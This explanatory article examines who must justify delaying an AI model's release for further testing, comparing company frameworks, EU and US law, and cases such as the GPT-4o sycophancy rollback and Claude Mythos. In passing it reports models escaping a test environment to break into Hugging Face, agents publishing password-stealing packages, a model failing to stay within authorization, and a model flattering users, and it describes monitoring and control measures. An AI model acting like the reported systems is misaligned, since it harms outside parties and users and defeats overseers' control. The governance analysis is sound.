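# Who must justify delaying an AI model's release for further safety evaluation

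## What has to be justified when a release is postponed for more testing?

AI developers test a new model before releasing it outside the company. Testers look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and for unreliable behaviour, such as ignoring limits a user has set. Sometimes a model gets through all the planned tests and someone still wants more. Either that person must then show why waiting is worthwhile, or the developer must show why it is safe to go ahead. Courts treat similar questions as matters of "burden of proof", and people who argue about AI releases have borrowed much of their vocabulary from law.

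Suppose a developer is five days from releasing an AI agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, with whatever passwords and permissions the customer gives it. The model has passed every planned test, but an evaluator asks for three more weeks. She points out that no planned test ran longer than four hours, while customers will leave the model running for days, and she doesn't know whether it will still keep to its permissions on day three. She has no transcript of the model misbehaving. To look for such failures she needs many long runs, because a batch of two hundred would miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs about four times in five. The product lead answers, just as accurately, that the model passed, that customers are waiting, and that someone could ask for three more weeks about any model.

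### How a model reaches its release date

A developer trains a model, evaluates it, usually lets its own staff work with it, and then releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this path into three stages: research, in which the model runs inside sealed-off computer environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concedes that its newer requirements slow releases down. Testing runs alongside all of this. Across the industry, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies set times for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.)

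Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, evaluators begin with automated tests and set in advance the scores that would signal danger. If the results leave doubt, they can run "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the company's November account of its process still includes both the advisory group and the board committee.

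Outside testers play a smaller part. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing remains within the companies that build the models. This has started to change a little. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a first round of agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire internal material such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. Apollo will study whether a model could covertly work against its developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure how far a model behaves as its makers intend, and look for gaps in them. The evaluator in the scene is doing something close to this.

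Her request comes at the final review, after internal use and before release. By then, everyone in the room has the test results, and every result is a pass.

### Why an open question is the hard case

People ask for a hold, a decision to postpone a release, for different reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

Sometimes a release is postponed because testers have found a failure. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Sometimes everyone agrees about the danger, but the protection against it isn't ready. That same month, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.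 This was a pause in training, not in a release, but the same kind of reason can apply to both. A release can also be postponed when nobody has found a failure and no safeguard is missing, but something important is still unknown.

Under OpenAI's procedure, the advisory group can either find that the safeguards fall short and recommend better ones, or ask for further evaluation because it can't yet tell whether they are good enough.

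Someone who wants to postpone a release can point to a known failure or an unfinished safeguard as the reason. If the reason is instead an open question about the model, they don't yet have the evidence that would justify the delay, because the extra testing is meant to produce it.

The product lead also has a point. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* opens by admitting that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so testers have to rely on proxies. Some failures are so rare that finding them may take prolonged observation, and evidence that inspired confidence in one model may not be enough for its successor. Every model is therefore released with open questions, so the fact that something remains untested can't show which releases should wait.

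So the evaluator needs to explain why her particular question matters. Customers will use the model for days, and the test plan covered hours. Kumari describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, a rival developer, argued that tests built on single prompts may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. This gives her some reason to think that length matters, though long conversations differ from multi-day computer tasks. She can also say that if the model oversteps its permissions in the long runs, the company should change or limit it before release.

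At most, this shows that the test is worth running, not that the model is dangerous. A good deal of confusion about delayed releases probably comes from treating those two claims as one. The evaluator can't yet support the claim that the model will exceed its permissions, but she can already argue that three weeks of long runs could change the company's decision, on a matter serious enough to justify the delay. A company that makes her prove the claim about the model first is demanding the test's result before it will allow the test.

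### Defaults, burdens and standards

The *default* is what happens if nobody makes a case for releasing or delaying the model. In the scene, the default is either to release the model on Tuesday or to hold it back. Every organisation that releases models has a default, even if it is unwritten, because the model will be either released or held back on the planned date even if nobody has made a case.

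The *burden of justification* is the duty to give evidence or reasons. If the party with this duty fails to meet it, the default stands. Lawyers divide the duty into two parts, a distinction that is useful here. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, by Prakken and Sartor, describes both.

The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence for a question to be considered. The standard is low. Some courts require only a "scintilla" of evidence, while others require enough that reasonable people could disagree. The evaluator must meet this burden to get her request onto the advisory group's agenda. The mismatch between four hours and several days would probably be enough, but unease alone probably wouldn't. If she falls short, the group never considers the question and the launch goes ahead.

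The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker. It applies only after all the evidence is in, and the party that bears it loses if the decision-maker is still in doubt. Prakken and Sartor add that one party's failure to persuade does not by itself establish the other side's claim. If the chief executive lets the launch proceed because the evaluator did not persuade him, he hasn't concluded that the model is safe, though someone will very likely describe his decision that way afterwards.

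The *standard of evidence* is how strong a party's evidence must be to meet its burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more probable than not. The evaluator might have to show that a serious failure is more likely than not, or only that it is a realistic possibility. Her evidence might well meet the second standard even though it would fail the first.

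The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the accused must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it, but the prosecution must then disprove it. If the same rule applied in the scene, the evaluator would have to show that her question is serious, and the product lead would then have to persuade the chief executive that the answer is no cause for worry.

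Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical burden", the pressure on whichever side would lose if the discussion stopped now. This burden can shift back and forth many times. If the evaluator produces one odd transcript, the product lead has to explain it, but the rule about who loses in the end does not change.

Two companies can agree about a model's risks and still make opposite decisions about releasing it, because they differ on who has to make the case. Suppose the model passed its four-hour tests, nobody has evidence about longer runs, good or bad, and both chief executives put the chance of a serious problem at five percent. The first company releases a model that passes the planned tests unless someone persuades the chief executive that it is dangerous. The evaluator can't do that, so the model is released on Tuesday. The second company holds a model back until someone persuades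 the chief executive that it is safe for the way customers will use it. The product lead can't do that, so the release is delayed.

Burdens work this way in court as well. According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a plaintiff with the burden loses unless someone introduces evidence that the event happened, and a defendant with the burden loses unless someone introduces evidence that it did not. Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, extends the rule to cases where "the answer is simply too difficult to find".

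Strong evidence would make the default irrelevant. Both companies would wait if the evaluator had caught the model using a password it had no right to use, and both would probably release if she had already finished the long runs and found nothing. When the question is still open, the outcome depends almost entirely on the default and the standard of evidence. These have to be considered together, because a company that waits by default but accepts modest reassurance may release more readily than one that releases by default but stops for any realistic worry. A company that waits by default and also demands certainty will never release anything, since nobody can test a model exhaustively.

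### The rule-out test and the safety case

Two instruments put the burden on the developer. Under a *rule-out test*, precautions apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. They therefore apply while doubt remains, even if no one has seen the model do anything wrong.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer writes it and someone else reviews it, assuming the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

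In the simplest safety case, which resembles a passed rule-out test, the developer argues that the system isn't capable enough to do serious harm, even if it tries. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists this "inability" argument as one of four kinds, along with control, trustworthiness and deference. It doesn't work for the model in the scene, which plainly can misuse a password if it has one. The developer would have to argue instead that the model won't do so, or that something will stop it.

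The words "for a stated use" matter because they allow a limited release. The product lead may be able to write a decent case today for sessions of up to four hours, which the tests covered, but not for sessions of three days. He could release on Tuesday with a four-hour cap while the evaluator does her long runs, which would settle much of their disagreement. It won't always be possible to limit use so neatly to what the tests covered.

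It is unsettled how much trust a safety case deserves. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the method, even in the older industries that use it. They add that practitioners mostly consider it effective, but critics think it can create false assurance. For AI, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls it "an aspirational north star".

### Two ways to be wrong

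The chief executive can release a dangerous model or delay a safe one. People tend to notice the dangerous release because the harm happens on a particular date to particular people, and investigators can often trace it through the logs to the model.

The harm from a needless delay is much harder to find. A customer who would have used the model to close a security hole three weeks earlier has no way of knowing it. The delay also prevents the company from gathering some of the evidence that would show it was a mistake, because nobody can observe how an unreleased model would have behaved in use. If the long runs come back clean, the product lead will say that the company wasted three weeks, and the evaluator will say that the purpose of the delay was to get that result. The result alone can't resolve their disagreement, so they would need to agree on how likely a bad result looked on the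 Thursday when she asked for the delay.

This is reasoning about how mistakes come to light, not a measured effect, and it has exceptions. A criminal may use a released model without anyone connecting the crime to it. Inside the company, before the decision, the effects of a delay are easier to see than the harm from a release. Everyone knows the launch date that would be missed, and a forecast shows the lost sales, while the harm has a small probability that one evaluator can't yet quantify.

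## Who has to show what under today's company rules and laws?

If the evaluator in the scene worked at OpenAI, her chances of getting three more weeks would depend first on model abilities she hadn't asked about. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that could seriously help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon until it is satisfied with the model's safeguards. A less capable model needs no such clearance. The product lead might therefore have to deal with her question about day three before releasing a model with these abilities, but she might have to justify the delay herself if the model lacks them.

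Other large developers have similar rules. The policies METR compared all set conditions for halting a deployment when a developer's safeguards can't manage the risk. It is harder to say what happens when nobody can tell whether a model meets those conditions. So for each company rule and each law, it helps to ask what happens if nobody shows anything, who must show what, whom they must convince, and who can order a hold.

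### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each ability, it sets two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which its rules require stronger safeguards.

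A model at the *High* threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse. In cybersecurity, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

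Release is the default for a model below High. If the automated tests raise no alarm, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend that nothing more be done. Anyone who thinks the tests missed something has to persuade the group to order a deep dive. One good argument for a deep dive is that OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Outsiders keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release. But the company leaves it to the group to judge how much allowance to make for this.

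At High, the default becomes to hold the model back. The company's staff must write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that each protection works, and the remaining risk. The advisory group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The evaluator is worried about what OpenAI calls "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI is still studying this ability and has set no threshold for it. But if a model is High in one of the three tracked areas, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes on its own initiative. The report could rest on the claim that the model reliably follows instructions, which OpenAI suggests supporting with evidence from large-scale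 use or testing in realistic settings. Tests of up to four hours would be weak evidence for a model that customers run for days, so the product lead would need the long runs as much as the evaluator does. If the model isn't High in any tracked area, nobody has to write the report, and the evaluator can request the long runs but has no rule that requires them.

OpenAI never specifies what level of confidence "sufficiently minimize" requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right about the standard of evidence. But the rule does determine who has to write the report, and a team that has to write down how each safeguard works may find a gap that no critic could have identified.

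The advisory group's doubts don't bind anyone either. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without waiting for the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". The group is also supposed to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which makes it harder to argue for a three-week delay. The chief executive may accept whatever risk remains. A product lead who fails to convince the advisory group may therefore still get the model released, unless the board's Safety and Security Committee steps in.

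Even who does the underlying work is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The 2025 text also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax the rules. In ordinary decisions, however, the advisory group already weighs the risk from other companies' models. The product lead can therefore argue that the danger already exists, and the evaluator, who knows about one model, is poorly equipped to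 rebut this.

### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

A lot depends on which side of a threshold the model falls on, and tests often can't establish that. Rule-out tests are meant for this situation.

The standard example is Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could give dangerous help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make biological or chemical weapons. Although it had not concluded that the model could do this, it released Opus 4 under a stricter level, with tighter filters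 and better protection against theft of the model.

Nobody had to show that Opus 4 was dangerous. The developer bore the burden of the doubt, but it still released the model. A rule-out test determines which precautions apply, and it delays a release only when those precautions aren't ready or nobody knows what they should be. A company that builds its safeguards early can therefore release models despite considerable doubt about their safety. This is an advantage of such rules, because they give developers who want to avoid delay a reason to prepare.

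OpenAI's text is less explicit about doubt. Its advisory group weighs all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In practice, the company has moved towards asking whether it can rule out a dangerous capability. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating only in September.

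Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets Critical Capability Levels, which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) says it reviews a safety case before any external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels. The company's staff must show that they have reduced the risks to a manageable level, and the company then explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also starts applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which reduces the damage if the tests are slightly wrong. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. The developer bears the burden at a critical level, as it does at OpenAI, but the people who review the case also work for Google.

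### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

Until February 2026, Anthropic made the strongest promise of the three. Its policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause development as part of that older design. If a model had reached a level and the matching protections weren't in place, the company was supposed to stop, so an evaluator could invoke the commitment without predicting any harm.

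Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for Anthropic's own safety work, and Risk Reports, in which the company must describe its models' dangers and what it is doing about them. It also contains industry-wide recommendations, some of which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone, and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

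People disagree about how much Anthropic's policy changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the rewrite, concedes that Anthropic had made it easy to think it was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause unilaterally. The post argues that the change was right, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. A critic discussing the post on another forum replies that if the promise depended on other companies, the policy could have said so. The critic thinks the change is massive because the old policy presented itself as unconditional.

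The critic has the better case on the wording. The 2025 policy opened with a commitment not to train or deploy without adequate measures, and that sentence gave no hint that competitors mattered. A later reservation allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but that is much narrower than a rule that lets the company carry on whenever it isn't clearly ahead.

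Under the old policy, an evaluator's evidence that a safeguard was missing was a reason to stop, but now it gives Anthropic something to explain in a Risk Report. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers the company selects. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate rules on when reviewers come in and what they may see. A bad review would embarrass Anthropic, but it is harder to say whether it would delay a release.

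At both companies, a case for delaying a release can fail because of a competitor's actions. OpenAI's clause applies once a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's rule depends on how far the company is ahead of its competitors. Neither condition depends on whether the model under evaluation will keep to its permissions over several days.

### Stricter rules for training than for release

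OpenAI has been rewriting its rules since the summer of 2026. In July, models that it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised to extend its Preparedness Framework so that the safeguards would cover training as well as deployment. Most of the existing framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

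One of the new rules sets an exact burden of justification. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models while they train or take tests that involve tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to pause, and the people who want to continue must show with near certainty that the alarm is false. OpenAI has published nothing this definite about releases, surely in part because stopping a training run for an afternoon disappoints far fewer people than missing a launch.

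At the end of September, OpenAI went further. In its guidelines on safety cases, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would be judged on the quality of the case in their performance reviews.

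These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If OpenAI follows them as written, its head of safety could stop a training run without anyone else's approval, but under the 2025 framework the same person could only advise against a release. This is strange because a release gives the model to far more people. A dangerous training run can still harm others outside the company, as happened to Hugging Face.

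OpenAI now requires a safety review before release, which partly closes the gap, and it lists safety cases among its new processes. But in its November blog post, OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 text made the group responsible for reviewing the reports for every deployment the framework covered. The change could be careless phrasing, or it could mean that some releases no longer go to the group. In that case, the evaluator would have lost the one body she could ask for more time.

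### What the law can stop

European law comes closest to putting the burden on the developer. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories may put a model on the market only after deciding that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of their own assessments. In most cases they must also have outside evaluators test the model. An untested use ought to count against release under the Code, since the safety margin is meant to account for such gaps in assessment.

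The company is the first to judge all this. No European official has to approve a model before launch. The Code isn't binding, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow it, and that signatories can expect "increased trust" in return, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has been able to use its powers since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider who refuses up to three percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". The burden of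 justification therefore starts with the developer, which has to satisfy itself before launch, and much of it shifts to the Commission when the Commission wants changes afterwards.

The Act may also apply too late to help an evaluator who wants a release delayed. It covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, but whether it covers models still in development is less certain. LawAI mentions a reading under which a model intended for the EU must comply from the start of its development, but the rules can't be enforced until it launches. If that reading is correct, the Commission can punish a company for releasing a model too early but can't make it delay the release.

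The Commission has to show a reason for concern, but it can't do that for an incident it hasn't heard about, and it depends for this information on the company that would suffer from its concern. Providers must report "serious incidents", but the Act defines these with finished AI products in mind, and the property damage that counts appears to mean physical damage. The Commission reads the duty as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, which is sensible but doesn't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

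California's law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a developer to delay a release. A developer that has followed its own framework and published the required documents may therefore release a model even if state officials think it is dangerous.

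The law makes a company's promises enforceable to some degree, and it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to publish something than to prove that its model is dangerous. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. To make the accusation, the group only had to look for the assessments and find that they were missing.

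This also gives companies a reason to be careful about which document they put a promise in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the California law and the European Code. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Regulators may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, though a court might see it differently.

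SB 53 has a worse weakness for anyone who wants more testing, because large developers can reduce what they must report by testing less. They must send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but only for the assessments they choose to carry out. LawAI observes that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. For example, a company that skips the evaluator's long tests on an internal model avoids having to report anything alarming they would have found. The duty to report incidents does little to correct this, because three of its four categories apply only after physical harm has occurred, and the law doesn't let the state's emergency office demand a technical investigation.

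The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and follows California in requiring published frameworks and incident reports. Even under the ban, the state would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable, and an unresolved question about a model is weak evidence of that.

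In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The suit concerns events that have already happened, and California has to prove its claims, as plaintiffs usually do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, can't be enforced in court, and doesn't change who decides on a release. It has had some effect, though, since OpenAI presents its agreements with outside assessors as partly a way of keeping its commitments under the accord.

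| Rule | If nobody shows anything | Who must show what, and to whom | Who can order a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model below High | Release | Whoever wants more tests must give the advisory group a reason | Chief executive or the board |
| OpenAI, model at High or above | Hold | Staff must show leadership that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Chief executive or the board |
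| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Hold, if the required safeguards are missing | Staff must show leadership that the safeguards match the model's level | Anthropic's leadership |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Depends partly on its lead over rivals | Anthropic must explain the risks in published reports, some with outside review | Anthropic's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, at a critical level | Hold | Staff must make a safety case to internal reviewers | Google |
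| EU AI Act and Code | Hold until the developer accepts the risk | Developer must justify that decision; the Commission must justify later intervention | The developer before launch, the Commission after it |
| California and New York | Release | Developer must publish its framework and risk summaries | No state official |
| White House Accord | Release | Signatories arrange outside checks of their controls | Only the company |

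### Who is entitled to more time

The evaluator wants three weeks, but nothing in OpenAI's framework entitles her to them. The advisory group can request more evaluation, and leadership can refuse. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results, but releasing on schedule after a four-hour test plan doesn't violate the framework. OpenAI sets no minimum testing period, and it brings in outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants them and good ones are available. The EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum number of days either, although the Code directs signatories to give evaluators enough time for the work.

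The company decides how much time outside assessors get. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which recounts this, is hostile to OpenAI, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company. But the investigators themselves acknowledged the problem with the AI agents, and a longer visit would probably have helped.

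The November 2026 agreements are more generous. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI will choose which employees the team may speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

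The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they wouldn't ordinarily cover a release five days away. The reported terms don't let an assessor postpone a release, but they let Apollo publish its findings, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. To use something an employee said, Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it, and it can tell readers when OpenAI declines. An assessor in the evaluator's position could therefore tell the public that nobody had tested the model beyond four hours, though quite possibly after customers had been running it for days.

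## What has been enough to hold a model back, and what has not?

Developers make most decisions about whether to delay a release, so an evaluator who wants more time needs to know what has persuaded them before. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described several of these decisions. In the earliest, OpenAI released a model that had good test results even though testers had doubts about it.

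### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with them when they were angry or full of doubt, and sometimes encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), treats this as a safety problem, partly because so many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

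Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good. So did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A few worried about a change in tone, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the fault, and OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured it.

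OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers, which the review calls the wrong decision. OpenAI did not hold the model back, so users found the fault. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

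OpenAI probably gave the numbers too much weight. An A/B test measures whether people like a model, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI's early explanation was that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. If that is right, the A/B test relied on much the same signal that had caused the problem, so it was unlikely to reveal it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't rely on that signal.

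In its review, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add a trial phase for volunteers.

The promise lowers the burden of production, because testers no longer need a number for their concerns to be considered. It leaves the burden of persuasion vague, since OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object or how strongly. The promise fits the evaluator with the four-hour test plan slightly awkwardly. She can name the gap that worries her, which the GPT-4o testers couldn't do, but unlike them, she hasn't noticed anything in the model itself.

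### Complaints about shortened testing

Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while one tester of a 2025 model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing.

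The Washington Post had published a similar story the year before, about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that safety staff felt pressure to finish a new set of tests in about a week, and that colleagues had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

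In 2024, OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In 2025, it replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, but OpenAI's replies don't really contradict their reports. The company accepted that testing took less time but disputed that it had become worse. Automation can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, as long as they already know which test to run. It helps less with abilities that testers only discover by working with a model for a long time. It also wouldn't remove the evaluator's problem, because even if she has enough computers to run hundreds of three-day sessions at once, each one still takes about three days.

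These reports describe 2024 and early 2025. By December 2025, Google had released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its main model, after "delays for safety evaluations", according to *AI Roundup 147*. The newsletter gives the delay one line and doesn't mention who asked for the evaluations or what they found.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos, was too powerful for general release. The company was worried by how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. Mythos had already found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* Anthropic gave the model to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar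 tool.

Here the developer itself raised the doubt. It had found a danger and lacked protection against misuse. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a fuller timetable that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in October. Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The June version was safer, and the company's head of product management called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

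Besides the safeguards, the extra months gave defenders time to work. Amodei argues that many companies got a head start on AI with strong hacking abilities, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月,为AI安全自断财路* (2026) recounts. That head start was probably short, because in October Anthropic described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting software flaws, and delaying one company's release doesn't slow the others. According to Tech Trenches, a technology blog that is very critical of Anthropic, the hold also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

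Amodei gave these dates in reply to a critic, and said the delay lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic lost a lot through the decisions Amodei listed, including this one, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Four months also overstates the delay, because Anthropic would have spent part of that time testing the model and preparing it for customers anyway, as developers always do.

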